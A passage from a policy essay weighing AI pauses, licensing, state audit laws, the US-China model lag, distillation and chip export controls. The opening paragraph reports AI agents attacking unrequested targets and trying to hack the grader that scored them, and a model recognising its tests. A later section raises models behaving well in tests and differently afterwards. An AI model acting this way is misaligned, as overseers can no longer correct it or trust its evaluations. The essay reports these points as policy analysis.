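That incident also counts against Belrose's optimism about alignment. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. Belrose had argued that training removes hidden plans because they do not help a model earn a better score. Breaking into the grader could raise a model's score, so training might reinforce it. GPT-6 Astra can also recognise many of its tests, which is a further problem because trial and error depends on seeing how a model normally behaves. None of this proves that any model has a secret long-term plan against people, which is mainly what she had tried to rule out.

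Belrose's expectation of gradual progress is now in doubt, but not refuted. If Amodei is right that AI is speeding up its own development, a sudden jump could happen even without a pause. Someone who accepted Belrose's reasoning about fast takeoffs might then support a slowdown, if it produced a smaller jump than uncontrolled self-improvement would. If automated research turns out to add little, her original comparison still favours continuing without a pause.

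She was right that the pause proposals of 2023 left out hardware, but the main proposals of 2025 and 2026 include hardware limits. Governments may not adopt those limits, and her doubts about a global agreement have held up well. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than a treaty to stop training. Her predictions about illegal laboratories and emigrating researchers remain untested because no government has imposed a general pause.

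The fear of tyranny depends on how governments would use their powers, so experiments on models cannot settle it. Better AI may strengthen that fear, since a government that used AI to monitor data centres and researchers could also use it to monitor everyone else.

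## The case against licensing AI models

Licensing is milder than a pause because a company can keep building stronger models as long as officials approve them, so it appeals to people who would never support a halt. In 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Microsoft's president soon made a similar proposal.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a system that would divide the making of a frontier model into three stages and attach conditions to each. If OpenAI trained a model in Microsoft's data centres, for example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train the model and another to release it. The conditions would include protection against theft, tests for dangerous abilities and monitoring after release. Smith, a policy analyst at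 the RAND Corporation, prefers this to relying on lawsuits, which begin only after harm has occurred. He also points out that a rival state could steal a model while the company is still training it.

Opponents of licensing say that officials could not enforce it and would not know which models to approve. They add that American law limits what a licence may cover, and that licensing would give too much power to large companies and their regulators.

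### Enforcement

In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor applied their general case against nonproliferation to licences in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expected licences to become easier to evade as training costs fell. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, took 384 chips for 60 days, which they priced at less than $1 million. That estimate uses the lowest cloud price they quote. At the highest, training would cost about $2.3 million, still a small sum for a government or a large company.

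They conceded that a licence covering only the most powerful models might be more practical, but thought it would buy "a few years of time" at most.

Falling costs are a bigger problem for licences meant to keep abilities scarce than for licences on the largest training runs. Matching an old model gets cheaper, but building the best one has become far more expensive. William Fithian's estimate of the chips behind GPT-6 Astra implies at least 500 times the chip time that Falcon needed, before allowing for faster chips. A regulator could probably find the few companies that train on this scale. But it could not keep Astra's abilities scarce once better methods made them cheap, and open-weight developers may reach the same abilities soon after the leaders do.

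In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler predicts "pirate AI" based on open models that anyone can download and alter. Wheeler saw similar evasion in radio when he chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, yet unlicensed stations keep appearing because the equipment is cheap. One that it shut down in his time was a laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. AI may be even harder to police than radio, because a model on a private computer sends out no signal for inspectors to trace.

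Zvi Mowshowitz noted that people who call licences unenforceable usually call them stifling too. He argued that both can hardly be true, because a rule that nobody can enforce should not hold back competition. He allowed that both could be true of a rule that hinders other developers, but not enough to make anyone safer.

One answer to him is that licensing restrains people who obey the law but not malicious ones. A university or start-up will comply to protect its reputation, but a criminal gang or hostile state has no such reason to. A reader of Mowshowitz's compared licensing to American controls on opiates, which reduced legal use but drove many people to illegal suppliers.

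That answer works only if malicious people can get dangerous models without relying on the licensed companies. They can do this with small, cheap models, so licensing those would burden honest developers and do little else. But large companies build the most advanced models, and a criminal has to use, download or steal one of theirs. A licence that made these companies guard and test their models better would affect criminals too, at least until someone else could build equivalent models.

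### What regulators would have to know

Even if every company complied, licensing would be of little use if officials could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compare licensing with three other tools. They ask whether each is technically possible, whether a government could run it, and which other goals it would undermine.

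| Tool | What a company must do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveal information about its AI | Some of the information may be impossible to collect, and agencies need experts to check it |
| Registration | Tell the government about its models | The criteria may not track risk, and the burden may fall on independent researchers |
| Licensing | Get permission first | Officials must set standards before they know how people will use a model, and the cost favours large firms |
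| Auditing | Let someone check its claims | Auditors need common standards and independence, and audits are expensive |

Registration and audit requirements amount to licensing in practice if officials must approve the registration or review the audit before a company can release its model.

Guha and colleagues doubt that officials could design an equivalent of the car crash test for general-purpose AI models. Engineers can test cars usefully because they know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers also keep changing models after release, often to repair faults. Requiring a new licence for each change would delay the repairs, but if no change ever required one, the public would soon be using a model that regulators had not examined.

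Approval can work for narrower AI. By August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI. The agency has also begun to let manufacturers describe planned changes to a device, so that one approval covers them. Guha and colleagues think this approach and its timetable may not suit frontier models.

Guha and colleagues also suspect that licences may target the wrong thing. Researchers at MIT reported in 2023 that chatbots could give students advice on causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues compared that advice with Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers there. They suggest investigating laboratories that make genetic material but do not belong to the industry's screening group. The comparison is three years old and provides little evidence about the models of 2026, but the case for checking laboratories still holds because it does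 not depend on how good the models are.

For AI itself, Guha and colleagues recommend that governments collect reports of harmful incidents, as they already do in aviation and medicine, and that independent auditors check companies' claims. A public board would inspect the auditors, as one has done for financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The existing board is an imperfect model, since it expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022. Guha and colleagues oppose a single AI regulator because at least eight federal agencies already have relevant powers and the government is short of AI experts.

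#### The comparison with medicines

Gary Marcus and others have proposed an agency like the FDA for frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what makes the FDA's system work. Under this system, which they call approval regulation, a company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go further.

Medicines suit this system unusually well. Every patient in a trial takes the same molecule, so regulators can combine the results from thousands of people. Doctors know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each will happen. Regulators can see who is running trials, and the companies are few enough to watch.

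Frontier AI currently lacks several of these advantages. Customers can change how dangerous a model is by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. Nobody can list all the harms it might do or estimate how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to financial stress tests, which before the 2008 crisis did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. An unreleased model, unlike an abandoned drug, can still be dangerous because a thief can copy and run it. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that training might teach a model to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. GPT-6 Astra's ability to recognise tests makes this worry much more serious.

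Enforcement is difficult even for medicines. Companies committed to 85 further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation is still possible despite these obstacles. The American government acquired its powers over medicines gradually. A 1906 law let it inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but it could not block most new ones until the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. AI regulators could likewise learn from reporting rules and better tests before they get the power to block models. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst accidents may be hard to recover from, which is a weakness of this gradual approach.

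Carpenter and Ezell also explain why the power to veto a release might be worth having. A drug company runs more tests than it otherwise would, and tries to keep the FDA's good opinion, because it will need approval for its next product. An auditor who cannot stop a release has much less influence. Smith agrees that the science of testing AI is at an early stage, but he would still make licences depend on rigorous tests and spend heavily on inventing them. Carpenter and Ezell's patient approach makes more sense if there are decades to learn in, as there were with medicines, but Amodei expects dangerous capabilities within months.

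### What American law allows

Companies would probably challenge a federal licensing law in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it could survive if Congress wrote it carefully. Scher also worked on MIRI's draft treaty and wants restrictions to succeed, so the obstacles he and Mark acknowledge deserve particular attention.

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. In the 1990s the creator of an encryption program called Snuffle challenged a rule that required a licence to export it. A district court agreed that software could be speech. The appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only gives instructions to a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect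 a model's algorithms but not its learned parameters. They think a licence with proper procedural safeguards would probably be lawful even if courts did protect model development.

Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend in court than a licence requirement for releasing models. Courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The Atomic Energy Act, which keeps some nuclear research secret, is a precedent, but the government would have to convince a judge that misaligned AI meets the test. This could be a problem for MIRI's proposed controls on research.

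Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. A president who ordered an agency to license models under an existing law would probably lose in court. Even with a new law, agencies make rules slowly, and Mark and Scher consider this slowness the largest obstacle to licensing.

Drug approval shows how slow licensing can be. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA's median drug review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the agency had cut the median for standard applications to about ten months, though researchers suspect it did so partly by accepting weaker evidence. A frontier model could be out of date before a ten-month review ended. Amodei's version of licensing would give an agency much less to do, because officials could block a model but would not have to approve every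 one.

### Licences and large companies

Wheeler mainly objects to what happens after a regulator grants a licence. Broadcasters originally received theirs on the understanding that they would promote fairness, competition and a diversity of voices. The industry then lobbied successfully to weaken or remove those duties, and the licence became a valuable asset that kept competitors out. Wheeler says the licence holders turned their economic power into political power.

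Entry is similarly expensive in medicine, where Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.141 billion, which few small firms can afford. In their 2023 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor feared that a few licensed AI companies would influence which opinions people consider acceptable. If every employer used the same licensed model to read applications, they might also all reject the same person for the same reason.

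Opponents of licensing described the companies' lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The companies had an obvious commercial motive. In a leaked email, a Google employee warned that the company had "no moat" against open models, and a licensing requirement could have protected it from that competition. Amodei's request in 2026 for an exemption from competition law revived the suspicion that the leading companies want a cartel.

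The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 is modest evidence against this suspicion. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Besides the safety protocol and the means of shutdown, their developers would have needed a yearly outside audit, and the state could have sued them over severe harm. It was not a licensing law, because developers would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the largest companies had wanted rules that small competitors could not afford, more of them would probably have supported it. But a company might welcome a federal licence that it helps to design and still resist a state law that exposes it to lawsuits.

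Other opponents worried about competition. Start-up investors and some academics thought the bill would discourage open-weight models, because a developer might be held responsible for what strangers did with a published model. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that a rule based on size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Guha and colleagues make the same objection to licences based on computing power.

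The AI industry may become just as concentrated without licences. Carpenter and Ezell note that the cost of training frontier models is rising quickly, which could leave a few dominant firms. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading company may pull further ahead, and MIRI fears that a few people in one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expected a handful of large companies to take much of the profit from generative AI. The objection that licensing concentrates the industry therefore depends on how much concentration it would add.

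Licensing might add to market concentration through the regulator's own preferences. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best when there are only a few companies to watch. An agency that wanted an easier job would then have a reason to tolerate an oligopoly.

Legislators can make regulatory capture less likely by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties. They can also give the agency enough experts and computing power of its own that it does not have to rely on the companies' advice. They can let the public comment on licence applications and take part in hearings, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Guha and colleagues would stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and would consider paying auditors from a common fund.

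Wheeler would keep the new agency and the safety standards that Altman proposed but drop the licence. He wants the standards to cover everyone who offers AI and to address its effects, whatever its design. The FCC already treats electronic goods this way. Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet the FCC's limits on radio interference, but its manufacturer did not need the FCC's permission to make toys.

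### The power of officials

Licensing would also let officials decide what companies may build and publish. A 2026 dispute showed how they might use this power, although no licence was involved. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

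Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court that the government typically reserves the supply-risk label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. He said the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California set one aside. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as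 supply chain risk* (2026). By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling.

The two cases came out differently largely because the laws are worded differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Two of the three appeals judges held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

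The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and Anthropic could still sell to people outside defence work, but a licensing agency could stop a company from selling a model to anyone. Opponents can reasonably fear that officials would use this power to make a company remove a safeguard, which is the opposite of what supporters of licensing want.

Yet the government did all this without a licensing law, and it also used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of use. Rejecting licences would leave those powers in place. The two rulings suggest that legislators should define an agency's powers narrowly, list the grounds on which it may refuse a model and forbid it from demanding weaker safeguards. Such limits would help only if courts enforced them quickly. The California court ruled almost six months after the Pentagon made its designation, although it had suspended the designation in the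 meantime.

### Audit and reporting laws in the states

Several states have chosen lighter rules than licensing. Illinois passed the strictest of these in July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Developers must also publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and register with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law protects whistleblowers and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

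These duties avoid several objections to licensing. Officials do not certify in advance that a model is safe, and they cannot withhold approval to put pressure on a company. Nobody needs permission to publish a model, so there is no prior restraint. The Illinois law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A start-up is therefore unlikely to have to pay for an audit. Illinois has adopted much of what Guha and colleagues recommended two years earlier.

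A fixed limit on computing power will miss dangerous models that developers train more efficiently, and one state has little power over a developer abroad. Levi and colleagues also warn of a patchwork of state laws. The audits check whether a company meets its obligations, which is easier than showing that its models are safe, so a company with an undemanding safety framework might pass. Mowshowitz's complaint about the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for California suggests that this is a practical concern.

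The new auditors will also need time to learn their work. Financial accountants took decades to develop professional standards, and Enron still collapsed in scandal. If incident reports and audits show which tests predict real harm, they could supply the evidence a licensing agency would need. But reports and audits do not require a company to wait for approval, so people who think the first serious failure could be irreversible will still want a power to prevent it.

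## How long a restriction would hold against rivals and open models

A pause or a licence can fail when a developer the rule doesn't cover catches up. A rule that keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals stops working once an open-weight model has the same ability. A rule that slows American companies keeps working longer, until a Chinese developer overtakes them. Critics expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. Supporters reply that the United States could extend that time, or that a few months are worth having.

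### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its researchers combined the results of many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it outscored the older model in as few as 5% of the samples drawn from the benchmark results. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

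Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, and researchers measure the gap between Chinese and American models separately from the gap between open and closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

An average over many benchmarks can hide the abilities that worry governments most, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skill directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026, reports how models did on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that needed only a technical background to ones that needed at least ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as the best closed models of four months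 earlier.

The researchers also let models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and no staff defend them.

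Safeguards barely hindered the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, they asked again. A full attempt on a network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with the Claude models that AISI used for comparison.

The lag may have stopped shrinking. In April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, better than GLM-5.2 but far behind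 the leading American models. The testers estimated the gap at about six months, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

All these figures may be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

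Publishing a model also doesn't necessarily mean that anybody can run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla listed 64 or more specialised chips to serve it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A small criminal group would have to rent that hardware or settle for a weaker model. This gives the public some extra protection, but none against a hostile state.

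Comparing models by their public release dates also understates the American lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and uses it internally until April, and a Chinese company matches it in October and publishes at once. The release dates are six months apart, but the Chinese company reached that level nine months after the American one. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models back for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for this reason, based on its writer's personal estimate. Those extra months matter in a race between countries, but they help hospitals and power companies much less, because these organizations cannot prepare with a model they are not allowed to use.

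The usual figures also measure only how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this does not show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. That depends on chips, talent and how much AI helps researchers. A six-month lag therefore does not guarantee that the United States could stop for six months and still be level.

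### Why followers might slow down too

A December 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would probably slow down too, because they rely so much on American work. This contradicts the common assumption that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and overtake American ones. The analysis puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow the Americans.

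The estimate comes mostly from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where Fist and Khan work. IFP found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated, partly from experiments by DeepSeek, that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation.

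Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, as Toner (2026) explained to a US Senate committee. It is often legitimate, as when developers make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls it "adversarial distillation" when a company uses it to extract the abilities of a rival's model without permission.

Copying a stronger model saves a follower money because a frontier developer has none to copy. The frontier developer has to use reinforcement learning, in which its model experiments with difficult problems until it finds solutions. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese company can train directly on the American model's answers. When DeepSeek trained a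 small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

If the figures Anthropic reported in September are right, five Chinese companies did this on a huge scale, collecting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, because followers gain in other ways too. They can buy training data for much less a few months after American companies paid a premium for it. They can steal secrets, or simply learn which expensive ideas worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But American companies also copy Chinese ones, particularly when the Chinese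 models are open.

If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The gap between the best American and Chinese public models might then change very little, while the gap between their best models overall, including unreleased ones, might grow. That would suit people who want longer testing before release, but not the AI Futures Project or MIRI, because capabilities would keep growing inside the American companies.

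How much distillation matters is uncertain. In 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Rodriguez reports IFP's estimate that it is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Epoch AI independently guesses that distillation can make a developer's computing power go several times further, but not ten times, and calls the evidence patchy. Smaller copies are also less capable. In one set of experiments, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, a fairly large copy scored 72.6%, and the smallest scored 28.9%. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more doubtful, and finds that Chinese companies' uses of Claude would have helped them to very different degrees.

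American companies are now trying to stop it. They hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data taken by 90% to 99%, but it expects people to find ways around the new measures. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign servers, some of whom sell their customers' conversations as training data. Companies also cannot hide the output that customers pay for, such as code.

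If the restriction succeeded, the American lead might grow towards 13 months, which would give the United States more room to slow down. But Chinese companies that had learned to do without American models would no longer slow down when the Americans did. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly did this partly to avoid trouble with the White House and partly because copying could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

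### What a cut in computing power would cost

A rough calculation from IFP's figures suggests that a cap that halved American computing power would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months.

How much of the lead would remain depends on how much distillation helps the followers. If it always saves them 6.5 months, each month the Americans lose shortens their actual lead by a month. If it always closes half the gap, the followers gain less from it as the gap shrinks, so each month lost shortens the lead by less than a month.

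| Cut in American computing power | Months of advantage lost | Lead left if copying is worth 6.5 months | Lead left if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Two thirds | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Three quarters | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |

The truth probably lies between the last two columns, because a follower who has nearly caught up has little left to copy. On either assumption, the United States could give up half its computing power and stay ahead. Ordinary safety rules would slow it very little by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main demands would cost perhaps 1% to 2%, and losing 2% of computing power would set the Americans back by about three days.

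The calculation treats the 16-fold figure as fixed, although China is building more chips and could pool the ones it has. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. That ratio is about five rather than 16, perhaps partly because it covers whole countries and not just the leading developers. At 3.25 months for each doubling, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of only about seven and a half months, before accounting for any copying. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* started from a fivefold advantage and forecast a lead of three to six months, which is reasonably consistent with this estimate.

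The calculation also assumes that extra computing power will keep producing as much progress as it has in the past. If AI agents take over more of the research, each doubling could be worth much more than 3.25 months, because the agents run on chips. A cut would then set the Americans back further, but China's shortage of chips would also hurt it more. The calculation does not cover a complete halt. Once American companies stopped, Chinese developers could catch up by copying and then continue, more slowly, with their own chips. For a pause of several years, the United States would need either an agreement with China or a way to stop it from getting chips.

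### Chip controls and the ways around them

China can't easily make the chips it needs. Western governments have kept ASML's most advanced printing machines out of the country since 2019. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and in December 2024 the United States stopped suppliers from selling it to China. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. 80,000 Hours also says the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The connections between chips are another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei had built a much faster network for its chips, but it still carried less than half as much data as Nvidia's.

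China gets much of its AI computing power from American-designed chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two thirds of the total by the end of 2027. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, mostly gaming cards because these fell just below the export limits. Smugglers have also relabeled top Nvidia chips with an invented brand.

The largest loophole in the American chip rules is renting. The rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but they did not stop those companies from using the same chips in somebody else's data centre. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They brought their training data in suitcases that each held 15 hard drives, and planned to fly home with the finished model. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned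 American chips in Thailand.

Governments can close some of these routes. After the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Late in 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting. Zhipu AI then reportedly delayed its releases because it lacked chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that the controls, together with the new defences against distillation, could widen China's lag to nine months.

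Some assessments of these controls come from companies with a stake in them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and wants them tightened. Nvidia's chief executive says they have failed, and his company has lost its Chinese market because of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls can hold back a whole industry but have much less effect on any single training run, since a country that is short of chips can still give enough of them to one project. Chip controls are therefore better at protecting a lead than at preventing a particular dangerous model.

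Both uses weaken as the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls. MIRI's treaty planners assumed a threefold fall each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the yearly fall may be tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* expects about a twentyfold fall over the next year, with wide uncertainty.

A training run small enough to escape the treaty's monitoring would match today's largest permitted run in two years at the tenfold rate and in about a year and a half at the twentyfold rate, instead of a little over four years. Progress would probably be slower under a treaty, because fewer people would do the research and there would be no newer models to learn from. Even so, the faster estimates suggest that the treaty would have to tighten its limit often or rely mainly on its ban on research.

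### The comparison with enriched uranium

The sceptics' case extends beyond smuggling. In *Regulating AI Development* (Hoover Institution, June 2026), Koonin, a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, argues that no inspection agency could do for AI what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and reactors that are visible to satellites, materials that inspectors can count, and tests that seismographs can detect.

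Koonin places biological weapons in the middle of a scale of detectability. They need no giant factory, but firms that make DNA can recognise dangerous orders, and a government that vaccinated its population before an attack would leave traces. He ranks AI as the hardest to detect, because a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. The methods are also in published papers. He concludes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

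That is true of small models and of models already published, but not of frontier models. A training run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra's, which Fithian estimates used more than 100,000 chips, needs a facility closer to a uranium enrichment plant than to a bedroom. It uses a lot of electricity, and the chips come from a few suppliers. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests looking at power use, materials and staffing for signs that a company is using banned chips. Such signs would help inspectors find a large data centre, but would not show them what it was being used for.

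AI chips are better compared with centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because both are durable, difficult to make and countable. But AI is harder to control in some important respects. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds every year, unlike the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Chips can be rented over the internet, and developers can train a model on another model's answers. Unlike a stolen warhead, a model's stolen parameters can be copied as many times as the thief likes. Controls on chips can delay the first dangerous model, but they do little once its parameters are public.

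Koonin also argues that, whether or not cheating can be detected, countries break agreements once keeping them requires much sacrifice, as many did with promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions. AI offers military power as well as wealth, so he expects the temptation to cheat to be greater than with emissions. He adds that few people gain from nuclear weapons, while doctors, farmers and software developers all gain from better AI and would press their governments to lift any restriction. An agreement would then bind open societies, whose compliance everyone could see, but not secretive ones.

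This is a serious objection to a treaty. It is weaker against export controls, because a supplier doesn't need the buyer's consent to stop selling chips. It also doesn't show that a short American slowdown would fail, since nobody in China would have to agree to one. Koonin opposes any rule that slows Western developers without slowing others equally. If ChinaTalk is right about drafting, some American rules would also slow developers outside the West.

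Koonin does think some measures can work. He wants American developers to keep records of tests and incidents for a government body, and he supports narrow agreements, such as one against using AI to design biological weapons. He also agrees with Manheim that nuclear controls slowed the spread of weapons, and supporters of a pause hope to do roughly the same with AI.

### What would settle the question

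The new defences against distillation are already a test of IFP's view. If they hold and IFP is right, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year, towards 13 months. If the lag stays at six or seven months, either distillation mattered less than IFP thought or Chinese companies have found a way around the defences. Only the first explanation would mean that an American slowdown would do little to slow China. Washington tightened the rules on renting chips at almost the same time, so researchers will find it hard to separate the two effects.

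The date when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on AISI's hacking tasks would show whether the lag stays as short as it was in early 2026 after a large advance in frontier models. American companies could also tell a government body when they finish training each model and when they begin to use it, which would replace ChinaTalk's two-month guess for that gap with a measurement.

Enforcement needs a separate test. IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's cooperation. A government could then ask one team to hide a forbidden training run and another to find it. The more often the second team succeeded over repeated trials, the weaker Koonin's claim that there is nothing to detect would be.

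Politicians would still have to decide how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington told her the United States must get further ahead before it could slow down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far. Unless politicians name a figure in advance, any lead can seem too small, so better measurements will not settle the argument.

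## How much safety a delay would buy

Even if the United States can slow down for some months and stay ahead of China, those months will make people safer only if protective work advances faster than the danger. How much safety work a delay adds can have little to do with how long it postpones dangerous models.

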